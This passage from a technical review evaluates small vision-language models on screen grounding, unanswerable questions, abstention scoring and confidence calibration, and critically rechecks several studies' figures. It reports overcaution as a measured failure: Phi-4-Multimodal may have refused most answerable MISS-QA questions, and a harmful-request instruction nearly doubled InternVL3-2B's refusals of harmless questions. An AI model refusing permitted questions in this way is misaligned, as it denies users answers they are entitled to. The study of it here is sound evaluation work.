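Many of the errors made by the two small models tested, ShowUI-2B and UGround-V1-2B, were near misses, and few were points in empty space. On ScreenSpot, a benchmark with web, phone and desktop screens, 75.9% of ShowUI-2B's points were inside the target, and another 8.6% were within 0.05 of it, on a scale where the screen is 1 unit wide and high. A test that marks only hits and misses would count a slightly misplaced click the same as a click on the wrong icon.

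The study also derives a confidence measure, the Peak Sharpness Score, from the values the model assigns to the digits 0 to 9 when it writes a coordinate. If the model is choosing 6, nearby digits such as 5 and 7 should also be fairly likely, because they represent nearby positions. The score should therefore be high when the values rise smoothly to a clear peak. For a peak at digit p, between 1 and 8, the formula is

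PSS = 4.5 · m · (p·|a₁| + (9 − p)·|a₂|) / 9

where m is the value at the peak, a₁ is the average slope from digit 0 up to the peak, and a₂ is the average slope from the peak down to digit 9. But an average slope depends only on its two end points. The formula therefore simplifies to

PSS = m · (m − (v₀ + v₉)/2)

where v₀ and v₉ are the values for digits 0 and 9. The values for the digits next to the peak have no effect, so the score doesn't measure smoothness. It mostly measures how strongly the model prefers its first choice.

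| Model | Correct | Near miss | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShowUI-2B | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| UGround-V1-2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

On ScreenSpot, the small models had clearly lower average scores for errors that weren't near misses. But the standard deviations were around 0.3, so the groups overlap heavily and an answer's score is a poor guide to which group it belongs to. For the mid-sized Qwen2-VL-7B, the score barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

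Cropping the screenshot around the model's first guess and asking again improved ShowUI-2B's accuracy from 75.1% to 79.0%. It also raised UGround-V1-2B's average confidence score for other errors from 0.25 to 0.46, so that model became more confident when it was wrong as well. The target was always present in these experiments, so they don't show whether the score would fall when a model points to a link that doesn't exist.

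### What can coordinates say about a written answer?

In all the tests of absent elements, the request wrongly implies that the element is on the page. A model asked for the position of a missing "Contact us" link must contradict the user to answer correctly. If someone asks how to contact the newspaper, the question is reasonable, and a model that replies "Click Contact us in the top menu" has invented the link. A model might accept a user's false description but rarely invent links, or the reverse. The rejection rate therefore can't be used to estimate how often written answers mention links or buttons that are not there.

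Coordinates can still help check a particular answer. After the model mentions "Contact us", a tester could ask for the link's coordinates and look at the box they mark on the screenshot. If the box surrounds those words, the link is on the page. If it surrounds "Subscribe" or an empty part of the menu, the model may have invented the link or misplaced a real one, and the tester would need to search the rest of the screenshot to find out which. Jin and colleagues' instructions for judging agents similarly call for checking both the named elements and the coordinates against the screenshot.

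A model giving coordinates for a link is weak evidence that the link exists, since Qwen3-VL-4B gave them for about two-thirds of the absent elements on VenusBench-GD. A refusal to give coordinates is more informative if the model rarely refuses when an element is present. A correctly placed box confirms that the link is on the page, but it is no evidence for claims about what the link does, such as that "Subscribe" opens a price list.

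## How are refusals and hedged answers scored?

A model that refuses or hedges on a question about a screenshot may be right to hold back, or it may have failed to read the page. Tests score such replies differently, so a cautious model can rank first under one rule and last under another. None of the tests described below uses web pages, so the examples again come from the invented news page.

### Four kinds of reply

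| Kind of reply | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention | How do I contact the newspaper? | "The page shows no contact link" |
| Needless refusal | When did the article come out? | "The page gives no date" |
| Hedge that still contains the answer | Who wrote the article? | "It seems to be Ana Ruiz, but I can't be certain" |
| Hedged non-answer | When did the article come out? | "It appears to be recent" |

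A grader can separate hedged answers, abstentions and hedged non-answers with two checks. If the reply contains a specific answer, the grader scores that answer and ignores the hedge. If it doesn't, the grader counts it as an abstention if it explicitly states that the page lacks the information, and otherwise as a hedged non-answer.

A hedged non-answer to an unanswerable question isn't an abstention. For example, a user who reads "There are probably several ways to get in touch" doesn't learn that the page shows no contact link.

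### A worked example

Suppose a test has 70 answerable and 30 unanswerable questions. Model A answers them all, Model B declines them all, and Model C answers some and declines the rest.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 42 | 0 | 40 |
| Wrong answers to answerable questions | 28 | 0 | 10 |
| Needless refusals | 0 | 70 | 20 |
| Correct abstentions | 0 | 30 | 20 |
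| Answers to unanswerable questions | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| **Score: right answers only** | 42 | 0 | 40 |
| **Score: correct abstentions also count** | 42 | 30 | 60 |
| **Score: also minus 1 per wrong assertion** | −16 | 30 | 40 |

If only correct answers earn points, Model A ranks first, even though its answers contain 58 unsupported or wrong claims, compared with 20 for Model C. Giving credit for correct abstentions puts Model C ahead. Subtracting a point for each wrong assertion also drops Model A below Model B, even though Model B gives no useful answers.

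The ranking also depends on the size of the penalty. If each wrong assertion subtracts c points, Model C scores 60 − 20c and Model B scores 30, so Model B ranks higher whenever c is above 1.5. The mix of questions can also change the order, because Model B's score equals the number of unanswerable questions. With 70 unanswerable questions, 30 answerable ones and no penalty, Model B would score 70 and Model C, at the same rates as before, would score about 64.

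It is therefore more informative to report two figures, accuracy on answerable questions and accuracy on unanswerable ones. Model A gets 60% and 0%, Model B 0% and 100%, and Model C 57% and 67%. Some researchers combine the two in a harmonic mean:

HM = 2 × answerable × unanswerable / (answerable + unanswerable)

This gives 0 to Models A and B and 62% to Model C.

Any of these scores can change depending on how the grader classifies hedged non-answers. A hypothetical Model D replies to all 100 questions with "The page may contain some relevant details". A grader who counts these replies as abstentions gives it 30 points, the same as Model B. A grader who counts them as wrong assertions gives it 0, or −100 with the penalty.

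### Does Phi-4-Multimodal know when to decline?

In *Can Multimodal Foundation Models Understand Schematic Diagrams?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a small model did remarkably well on unanswerable questions. The study's benchmark, MISS-QA, has 1,500 questions about diagrams in AI research papers. Annotators wrote each question after seeing only the diagram, abstract and introduction, then checked whether the full paper answered it. They found that 398 of the questions were unanswerable.

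The model receives the diagram, its caption and the text of the paper. The prompt tells it to end with "I do not know" if the paper doesn't contain the answer. A judge model, GPT-4.1, scores each reply 0, 0.5 or 1.

Phi-4-Multimodal scored 93.3% on the 225 unanswerable questions in the 1,000-question test set, the highest of the 18 models. Human experts scored 85% on a much smaller sample. But Phi-4-Multimodal scored only 32.4% overall, and a program that always wrote "I do not know" would have scored 22.5%.

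Phi-4-Multimodal scored about 15% on answerable questions, as calculated from the published figures. It earned about 324 points in total, 210 of them on unanswerable questions, which leaves about 114 points for the 775 answerable questions.

| Model | Unanswerable questions | All questions | Answerable questions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal (small) | 93.3% | 32.4% | 15% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision (small) | 81.3% | 30.3% | 15% |
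| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (mid-sized) | 37.8% | 42.1% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (large) | 88.0% | 67.3% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 (large) | 60.0% | 77.8% | 83% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash declined almost as many unanswerable questions as Phi-4-Multimodal and still did well on the answerable ones. Phi-4-Multimodal's 15% on the answerable questions could come from needless refusals or from wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues give a breakdown that would separate the two for only four models, and Phi-4-Multimodal isn't one of them.

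A reply earns at most one point, so Phi-4-Multimodal's score means it attempted at least 114 of the answerable questions, or 15%. It attempted only about 7% of the unanswerable ones, so it seems to have had some ability to tell the two kinds apart. But it may have needlessly refused as many as 85% of the answerable questions.

#### The same model on other documents

*Benchmarking Visual LLMs Resilience to Unanswerable Questions on Visually Rich Documents* (2025) introduced a test called VRD-UQA, in which Phi-4-Multimodal rarely declined unanswerable questions. If the model had good judgment or a fixed habit of declining, it should have declined these too. The researchers took real questions about multi-page documents and replaced details with others from the same document, such as 2009 with 2011. After a model and people checked the results, 593 unanswerable questions remained. On the example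 page, a similar swap would turn "When did Ana Ruiz publish the article?" into "When did Ana Torres publish the article?"

The model sees the document one page at a time and should reply "No answer" on every page. Page-level accuracy is the share of pages on which it gives that reply. Document-level accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model is correct on every page, so it is much stricter for long documents. A model that was correct on 90% of pages, with independent errors, would be correct on 59% of five-page documents.

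| Model | DUDE documents: pages | DUDE: whole documents | MPDocVQA documents: pages | MPDocVQA: whole documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal (small) | 24.8% | 7.0% | 21.1% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (mid-sized) | 83.5% | 46.0% | 88.1% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (large) | 75.4% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 58.1% |

Phi-4-Multimodal was the only small model tested. Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined far more often than Phi-4-Multimodal on this test, but far less often on MISS-QA.

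The prompts for these results also told the models that a question might have no answer, so permission to decline doesn't explain the difference. The text supplied with the image may explain part of it. MISS-QA gives the model the whole paper as text. When the researchers added the text of each page to the VRD-UQA prompt, Phi-4-Multimodal's document-level accuracy rose from 7.9% to 43.9% on DUDE questions with one swapped detail. But VRD-UQA has no answerable questions, so a model that always wrote "No answer" would score 100%. The gain may have come from Phi-4-Multimodal detecting more of the swaps or just declining more often.

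Unanswerable questions also differ in difficulty. *TUBench* (2024) reports that models easily recognise an unanswerable question when it has little to do with the image, but do worse when it closely matches the image. VRD-UQA's swaps keep the question closely matched to the document.

### How much does a stronger instruction help?

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested how instructions affect large models. Their benchmark, MM-AQA, has 2,079 items, 553 based on illustrated exam questions and 1,526 on long documents. They made nearly half of the items unanswerable with 22 kinds of change. Some changes damage the image, for example by masking, cropping or blurring the part that matters. Others hide the page with the answer, add a caption that contradicts the evidence, or change the question to ask about a year the document doesn't cover.

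The standard prompt left models free to abstain without encouraging it. A stronger version spelled out consequences for wrong answers.

| Model and items | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, exams | 1.2% → 41.5% | 60.7% → 59.7% |
| GPT-5, exams | 4.9% → 37.2% | 68.3% → 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, exams | 4.0% → 18.2% | 50.0% → 47.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, documents | 17.0% → 71.2% | 67.3% → 64.6% |
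| GPT-5, documents | 2.0% → 53.5% | 62.9% → 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, documents | 3.6% → 37.9% | 58.2% → 59.8% |

Claude's overall abstention rate suggests that, under the stronger instruction, it refused about 14 of the 300 answerable exam questions. It gave only about three fewer right answers, so it would probably have got most of the refused questions wrong.

Adding a second model call to check each answer was much more expensive. With the standard prompt, it raised Claude's abstention rate on unanswerable exam questions to 82.9% but lowered its accuracy on answerable ones to 38.2%. These rates imply that the system refused about half of the answerable questions.

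Madhusudhan and colleagues also combine the outcomes in one figure, the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (R·U − W·N) / √((R + W)(R + N)(U + W)(U + N))

Here R is the number of right answers, U of correct abstentions, N of needless refusals, and W of wrong answers of both kinds. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. Model C in the worked example scores 400/2,400, or 0.17. Models A and B get no score because the formula would divide by zero. Claude without the extra check had the best average score on MM-AQA, 0.34.

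With the stronger instruction and step-by-step reasoning, Claude declined 86.4% of document questions when the evidence was missing, but only 37.6% when a caption contradicted it. It declined 26.2% of exam questions when part of the image was masked or cropped. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models abstain when a gap is obvious but try to answer despite damaged evidence. A half-legible byline would resemble the less obvious cases.

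MM-AQA's scoring could misclassify hedged answers because it detects abstentions by searching for set phrases. For example, it might count "The exact time cannot be determined, but the article came out on 14 October" as an abstention, even though the answer contains the right date.

#### Asking about answerability separately

Small models may recognise unanswerable questions better than their replies suggest. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, tested eight open models, including the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 300 questions about photographs, half of them unanswerable. The models abstained on 11.4% of the unanswerable questions on average when just given the questions, but correctly classified 78.0% of them as unanswerable when asked whether each question was answerable.

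But when asked the separate question, the models also wrongly rejected 22.8% of the answerable questions, all of which they had attempted when answering directly. A tester who used this check to filter answers would lose the replies to those questions.

He and Chen then looked at Qwen2.5-VL-3B's activations while it was answering directly. A score based on these activations ranked an answerable question above an unanswerable one 90% of the time, so they contained information about answerability even when the model's reply didn't reflect it. Huang and colleagues found something similar when phone agents received impossible instructions.

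Training the model to begin its reply with an explicit decision to answer or abstain raised the share of correct decisions from 56.7% to 86.3%. Always answering would have scored 50%. This measure covers only the decision, so a model that correctly decides to name the author gets full credit even if it gives the wrong name.

### Does the model decline for the right reason?

"The page shows no contact link" and "I can't help with that" are both refusals, but only the former gives evidence that the model noticed what was missing. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, separated the two. They used a judge model to sort replies into four groups:

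- attempted answers, including hedged ones
- refusals that cite missing or unclear evidence
- refusals that cite safety
- refusals that give neither reason

A separate label marks mixed replies, which contain both a refusal and an attempt to answer. "The page doesn't name the author, but it was probably Ana Torres" would be mixed. The PaliGemma reply quoted earlier, which said the model wasn't trained to answer, would probably count as a refusal that gives neither reason.

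They tested InternVL3-2B, a small model, and two mid-sized models on 900 unanswerable questions about 176 general images. About a third of the questions were subjective or philosophical, unlike most questions about a web page. These are InternVL3-2B's results with different instructions before the question:

| Instruction | Refused | Refused because of missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 8.6% |
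| Refuse if the image lacks the evidence | 40.9% | 31.7% |
| Refuse only if the request is harmful | 27.1% | 16.0% |
| Refuse if the request should not be answered | 55.3% | 37.3% |

Although the questions were harmless, the instruction about harmful requests nearly doubled refusals from the small model, InternVL3-2B. It had much less effect on the mid-sized models. InternVL3-2B also refused more often with the most general instruction than with the one about evidence, while the mid-sized models did the opposite. The small model may have been responding partly to the mention of refusing, and not only to what was missing from the image.

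Moving the evidence instruction after the question lowered the refusal rate by about 8 percentage points for both InternVL3 models but raised it by 15 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Testers who used the same words in a different order could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

Further training on example replies had a larger effect. InternVL3-2B then refused 87.7% of the questions when given no instruction and 99.7% when given the evidence instruction. In one of these conditions, though, 30.8% of its replies were mixed, meaning a user would still see the unsupported answer.

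Suresh and colleagues checked for needless refusals by asking the trained models to describe each image, and none refused. But describing an image is much easier than deciding whether it answers a question, so a model could pass this check and still refuse to read out a visible date.

None of the four groups suits a hedged non-answer such as "It appears to be recent", which neither refuses nor gives the date. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric that handles vagueness better. It tests 14 models, one of them small (Gemma-3-4B), on 3,146 faulty inputs, mostly based on academic questions with images. A model gets credit for detecting a fault only if it explicitly flags the input as faulty. Judges then give its diagnosis and its remedy up to 2 points each. A vague request for clarification gets only 1 point as a remedy. On average, models detected 33.2% of the faults. MMPCBench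 contains only faulty inputs, so, like VRD-UQA, it can't measure needless refusals.

### Steering a model toward abstention

In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) changed models' activations, without retraining the models, to make them abstain more often. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

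They ran the mid-sized LLaVA-1.6 7B on 25,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs, each with an "Unanswerable" option. Using only the questions it got right, they compared which features were active when it abstained and when it answered, then selected the three features most associated with each choice.

The steering takes place while the model reads the image and question, before it writes anything:

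h′ = h + g·α·(v_A − v_C)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v_A is the combined direction of the abstention features, v_C is the combined direction of the answering features, and α is the strength. The gate g is between 0 and 1, and is close to 0 when the abstention features are mostly inactive, which is meant to protect answerable questions.

The main test was UNK-VQA, which uses multiple-choice questions about photographs.

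| Model and method | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B, unchanged | 33.2% | 37.5% | 35.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B, told to abstain when unsure | 93.8% | 6.1% | 11.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B, steered | 50.3% | 31.5% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, unchanged | 12.6% | 43.4% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, told to abstain when unsure | 16.4% | 43.0% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, steered | 50.9% | 32.4% | 39.6% |

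The same instruction made LLaVA decline nearly everything but hardly affected the small Qwen3.5-2B. Steering affected the two models more similarly, but it made Qwen3.5-2B lose a quarter of its right answers. A simpler method, rejecting answers that the model rated as unlikely to be true, performed almost as well, with a harmonic mean of 38.3% for Qwen3.5-2B.

The value of this trade depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. If correct abstentions count as right and these rates hold, steering improves Qwen3.5-2B's total score only when more than about 22% of questions are unanswerable. If about 10% are, as in ScreenQA, steering would lower its total from 40% to 34%.

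Steering reduced accuracy on answerable questions much less on MM-UPD, a test that pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version. In the part where the question doesn't fit the image, steering raised Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy on unanswerable versions from 44.2% to 73.6%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell by about 1 point. The share of pairs where it got both versions right rose from 31.2% to 50.7%.

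### Which tests could be adapted for web pages?

| Test | Images | Small models tested | Can it detect needless refusals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISS-QA | Diagrams, with the paper's text | Phi-3.5-Vision, Phi-4-Multimodal | Yes, with a full breakdown |
| VRD-UQA | Multi-page documents | Phi-4-Multimodal | No |
| MM-AQA | Exam images and documents | None | Yes |
| He and Chen's test | Photographs | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Yes |
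| Suresh and colleagues' test | General images | InternVL3-2B | Only refusals to describe an image |
| MMPCBench | Mostly academic images | Gemma-3-4B | No |
| UNK-VQA and MM-UPD, as used for Dr. No | Photographs and other images | Qwen3.5-2B | Yes |

MM-UPD's paired design would suit web pages, but the wording of its questions and options can reveal whether a question is answerable. A simple classifier that He and Chen trained on this text alone separated answerable from unanswerable questions 90% of the time.

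A web-page test could avoid this by asking the same question about two versions of a page. One version of the example page would have a Contact item in the menu, and the other wouldn't. The model would earn a point only if it named the item for the first version and said that the second showed no contact link. A model that always answered, always declined or was always vague would score 0.

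## Does a small model's confidence show when it is wrong?

A small model's stated confidence is a poor predictor of whether its answer is right. The probabilities it assigns to the words it generates are often a better one. However, the best results for small models come from a multiple-choice test with food photographs, and results are weaker on screenshots, medical images and open-ended questions.

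### Tone, stated confidence and token confidence

A fluent tone is no evidence that an answer is grounded, because a model names an author in the same tone whether or not it can read the byline. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) found in *Reading or Guessing?* that vision-language models transcribing printed Ancient Greek and Arabic can produce fluent text that isn't on the page. When they altered characters on the page, the output of all five models differed more from the displayed text than that of two conventional recognition systems.

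Stated confidence is the number a model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "Confidence: 90". The model generates this number the same way it generates the rest of its reply, so the number need not match the model's chance of being right.

Token confidence comes from the probabilities the model computed while writing the answer. For an answer of T tokens, it is their average:

c = (1/T) Σₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

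As before, x is the image and question, and yₜ is the token at step t. Some researchers use the geometric mean instead, which gives more weight to very unlikely tokens:

c = exp((1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x))

Either version requires access to the probabilities, which open models provide and many commercial services don't.

The length of the answer affects both averages. Suppose each word is one token, and a model answers "Ana Torres" with a probability of 0.98 for "Ana" and 0.50 for "Torres". Its token confidence is 0.74, or 0.70 with the geometric mean. If it writes "The author of the article is Ana Torres" and gives every word except the surname 0.98, the averages rise to 0.92 and 0.90, even though the surname's probability is still 0.50.

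### Calibration error and error detection

Calibration error measures whether confidence matches accuracy on average. A tester sorts the answers into M bins by confidence and compares the two within each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, and the other two terms are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. If a model is right 70% of the time when its confidence is about 0.9, that bin has a gap of about 0.2.

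Error-detection AUROC measures whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A tester pairs every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + half the ties) / all pairs

A model can have a perfect calibration error and an AUROC no better than chance. Suppose it gives ten answers, nine of them right, and states a confidence of 0.9 for each. All ten fall in one bin, where accuracy and average confidence are both 0.9, so the calibration error is 0. But the wrong answer ties with each of the nine right ones, so the AUROC is 0.5. A user can tell from the stated confidence that about one answer in ten is wrong, but not which one.

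If the model's stated confidence had been 0.6 for the nine right answers and 0.3 for the wrong one, the calibration error would be 0.39. But the AUROC would be 1, and the user could find the mistake by checking the answer with the lowest confidence. AUROC is therefore the more useful measure for deciding which answers to check.

### A test with food photographs

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compares stated confidence with token confidence on the same answers. Two models, Qwen2-VL-2B and the 2.2-billion-parameter SmolVLM, had to choose the right dish from four names for each of 100 food photographs.

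Ferdous also damaged the photographs in six ways (compression, motion blur, darkness, glare, rotation, and shrinking followed by enlargement), each at three levels of severity. With the undamaged photographs, this made 19 conditions and 1,900 answers per model.

Qwen2-VL-2B stated an average confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, whatever its accuracy. These are some of its results:

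| Photographs | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Mild darkness | 99% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Moderate darkness | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strong motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Shrunk to 15%, then enlarged | 92% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Strong glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe darkness | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Except in severe darkness, the AUROC for token confidence ranged from 0.82 to 0.99 wherever the model made mistakes. In severe darkness, accuracy fell to about the 25% expected from random guessing. Average token confidence fell by only 0.06 and stated confidence by only 0.03, so a user relying on either would have had almost no warning of the drop in accuracy.

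In 15 trial attempts with three prompts, SmolVLM gave a readable confidence figure once and otherwise just named a dish. Its token confidence was a weaker signal of whether its answer was right than Qwen2-VL-2B's, with an AUROC from 0.54 to 0.96. The lowest value, close to chance, came in severe darkness, where its accuracy was 42%.

#### Few mistakes to detect

These AUROC figures are less precise than they look. Qwen2-VL-2B made only one mistake on the undamaged photographs, so the 0.92 means that the wrong answer had lower token confidence than about 92% of the right ones. Ferdous gives a 95% interval of 0.86 to 0.97 from repeatedly resampling the same answers, but resampling can't show how confident the model would have been in a second mistake, so the real uncertainty is much larger.

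Ferdous calls the advantage of token confidence statistically robust in four conditions where the intervals for the two signals don't overlap, but the model made only about one mistake in each. Four other conditions give better evidence: moderate darkness, strong motion blur, and the two stronger levels of shrinking. The intervals don't overlap there either, and the model made five to eight mistakes in each.

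Qwen2-VL-2B made many mistakes (about 78) only in severe darkness, where token confidence did no better than stated confidence. SmolVLM made about 26 mistakes under strong glare, and its AUROC was 0.67. Token confidence may therefore work best when a model makes few mistakes.

The prompt may also have influenced stated confidence, because its example reply gave a confidence of 85, close to the figures Qwen2-VL-2B kept writing. Ferdous acknowledges that the wording may explain part of this and that other prompts need testing.

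#### Why rescaling doesn't help

Temperature scaling, a common remedy for poor calibration, stretches or compresses all confidence scores by the same rule. Ferdous fitted this rule to Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence on undamaged photographs. The fitted rule raised a stated confidence of 0.90 to about 0.99 and reduced the calibration error on those photographs from 0.090 to 0.002.

In severe darkness, the same rule raised the calibration error from 0.650 to 0.756, because it made the model's confidence scores even higher when most of its answers were wrong. Temperature scaling also doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so it can't improve AUROC.

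### Size and compression

Ferdous's second study, also from July 2026 and introduced earlier as *Bigger or Cheaper?*, asks which model to run when memory is limited. It uses the same kind of food test and compares Qwen2-VL-2B, a compressed copy of it, and a compressed copy of the mid-sized Qwen2-VL-7B. Compression here means storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16. These are averages over the 19 conditions:

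| | 2B | 2B, compressed | 7B, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| Replies with a readable confidence figure | 99% | 64% | 100% |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, token confidence | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Compressing the 2B model lowered its accuracy by less than two points but made its token confidence much less useful. The compressed 7B model had the best token confidence of the three, but its stated confidence was weak, with an AUROC of 0.60 or less in 8 of the 19 conditions, so a larger model doesn't necessarily state its confidence well.

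Ferdous concludes that when computer memory is limited, a larger compressed model is a better choice than a smaller uncompressed one. The results support that for this test, but the study doesn't include an uncompressed 7B model, so it can't show how much compression degrades a model of that size.

Part of the fall from 0.95 to 0.80 may come from the format of the replies. The compressed 2B model often left out the requested format and wrote only the name of the dish. The first token's probability in such a reply depends on both whether the model follows the format and which dish it names. Right answers could therefore get low token confidence just because the model also put probability on starting with the requested format.

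Compression can make a model's confidence more or less reliable. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) studied CLIP-type models, which match images to text and don't write answers. Compression improved calibration in many models trained on carefully selected data and worsened it in models trained on noisier web data. Compressing the part that processes text did more harm than compressing the part that processes images. The study measured calibration error, which can fall without confidence becoming better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

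#### What if the model answers only when it is confident?

A system can use confidence to decide which answers to show and which to withhold or pass to a person. Its coverage is the share of questions for which it shows an answer, and its risk is the share of shown answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve shows how risk changes as the system lowers the confidence it requires and coverage grows.

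Suppose a model gives ten answers and two are wrong. If the wrong ones have the lowest confidence, the system can show the other eight with no risk. The risk rises to 11% with nine answers and 20% with all ten. If every answer has the same confidence, the system has no basis for choosing among them, and the expected risk is 20% at any coverage.

The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. In the example, it is about 0.03 for the first model and 0.20 for the second. For token confidence, Ferdous reports average areas of 0.017 for the 2B model, 0.048 for its compressed copy and 0.008 for the compressed 7B model. When the 7B model answered only the 80% or so of questions it was most confident about, almost all its answers were right.

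In practice, someone has to fix a system's threshold before knowing how bad the images will be. Ferdous set each compressed model's threshold so that the model answered 90% of the questions about undamaged photographs, then used the same threshold on damaged ones.

| Model and photographs | Questions answered | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, undamaged | 90% | 98% |
| 2B, strong glare | 65% | 82% |
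| 2B, severe darkness | 48% | 88% |
| 7B, undamaged | 90% | 100% |
| 7B, strong glare | 44% | 100% |
| 7B, severe darkness | 39% | 100% |

The 2B model answered fewer questions as the photographs got worse, but still too many to keep its accuracy. The 7B model made no mistakes above the threshold, partly because it was too cautious. In severe darkness, it got about 80 of the 100 questions right, but only 39 of those answers passed the threshold. The system therefore withheld about 41 right answers to block 20 wrong ones.

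Ferdous calls the 7B threshold safe, which is too strong a claim for this amount of data. Even if the true error rate were 7%, a set of 39 answers would contain no mistakes about 6% of the time.

#### Why did the same model score 22% and then 60%?

The uncompressed Qwen2-VL-2B got 22% of the questions right in severe darkness in the first study and 60% in the second. Both studies describe the same source of photographs, random seed, prompt and reduction in brightness (to 15% of the original). Neither explains the difference, which is far too large to be due to chance.

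A change in scoring can explain at most part of the 38-answer difference between the two scores. The second study accepts a bare dish name as an answer, whereas the first describes reading the answer only from a labelled line. But the uncompressed model gave a readable confidence figure in 99% of its replies, so it rarely departed from the layout. Fewer than 30 replies did so, too few to explain the whole difference even if they all came from severe darkness.

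The model's average accuracy on the other conditions moved in the opposite direction, from 96% in the first study to 92% in the second. A fault in the darkening step alone wouldn't cause that drop, but different photographs or different wrong options might, and both studies drew the wrong options at random. The darkening step also added random noise. Neither study reports the noise's strength, so a change in it could account for the jump from 22% to 60%. Someone would have to compare the two studies' released code to find out.

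Until then, the 22% isn't a reliable estimate of this model's performance in darkness. The claim that token confidence fails in darkness is also in doubt, since it comes from the run with the unexplained score. In the second study, the 7B model's token confidence still had an AUROC of 0.89 in severe darkness, based on about 20 mistakes.

### Do smaller models make different mistakes?

In the comparison mentioned earlier, Erol tested SmolVLM2-500M against a compressed copy of the mid-sized Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each model answered 2,000 questions about photographs from the VQAv2 dataset and wrote short captions for 2,000 photographs from the COCO dataset.

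| | SmolVLM2-500M | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, VQAv2 | 47.8% | 55.6% |
| Accuracy, COCO | 92.2% | 91.0% |
| Calibration error, VQAv2 | 0.228 | 0.443 |
| Calibration error, COCO | 0.431 | 0.087 |
| Agreed that something visible was absent, VQAv2 | 98% | 51% |
| Agreed that something visible was absent, COCO | 100% | 14% |

#### Types of error

A judge model, GPT-4o, sorted 100 wrong answers from each model on each dataset into the categories described earlier. On VQAv2, semantic drift made up 69% of SmolVLM2's errors of the three main types and 52% of Qwen's. On COCO, 47% of SmolVLM2's errors were object blindness, compared with 17% of Qwen's.

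Surprisingly, the larger model, Qwen, seemed more likely to say what is typical of a scene regardless of the image. This prior bias accounted for 20% of Qwen's errors on VQAv2 and 4% of SmolVLM2's, but these percentages leave out errors in the other two categories and represent only about 11 and 3 answers. GPT-4o also had to guess whether a model had ignored the image from the text alone, without seeing the photographs.

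#### Token confidence

SmolVLM2 had the lower calibration error on VQAv2, but its token confidence was barely useful for finding mistakes. Its accuracy stayed between 42% and 50% as confidence rose from 0.4 to 0.9. It reached 72% only above 0.9, and just 144 of the 2,000 answers had confidence that high. The published bins imply an AUROC of about 0.56 on VQAv2, counting answers in the same bin as ties. The AUROC on COCO is also about 0.56, and both are far below most of the values for food photographs.

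Qwen's token confidence was above 0.9 for every answer and averaged 0.999 on VQAv2, although 44% of its answers were wrong. Erol concludes that token confidence carries no information about which answers are right, but the binned results can't establish this. If right answers averaged 0.9999 and wrong ones 0.998, all of them would be in the top bin, and a suitable threshold could still separate them.

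The software may also partly explain the figures. Most photographs have many reasonable captions, so an average of 0.998 per token on COCO is surprisingly high. If the software applies a sampling temperature close to zero before it records the probabilities, the chosen token gets a probability of almost 1 however uncertain the model was. Erol accepts that the near-constant values could be an artefact of short answers, but that wouldn't explain the high average on captions.

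#### Agreeing that a visible object is absent

The models differed most on a follow-up question: "Is it true that '[answer]' is NOT shown in this image?" Erol used only photographs where both models had been right, inserted the model's own earlier answer, and asked for yes or no. The correct reply was therefore always "no". On the 100 COCO photographs, SmolVLM2 never replied "no", while Qwen failed to do so for 14.

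A model that answered "yes" to everything would also fail every time, so the result doesn't show whether the model misunderstands "not" or agrees with whatever it reads. To separate the two explanations, half of the questions would need to name something absent, so that "yes" was sometimes right.

The COCO question is also less simple than it sounds, because the inserted answer is a whole caption, and a caption counted as right if it shared just one meaningful word with the reference. A model that had described "a man and a dog on a beach" when there was no dog could reasonably agree that this scene was not shown, even if its caption counted as right.

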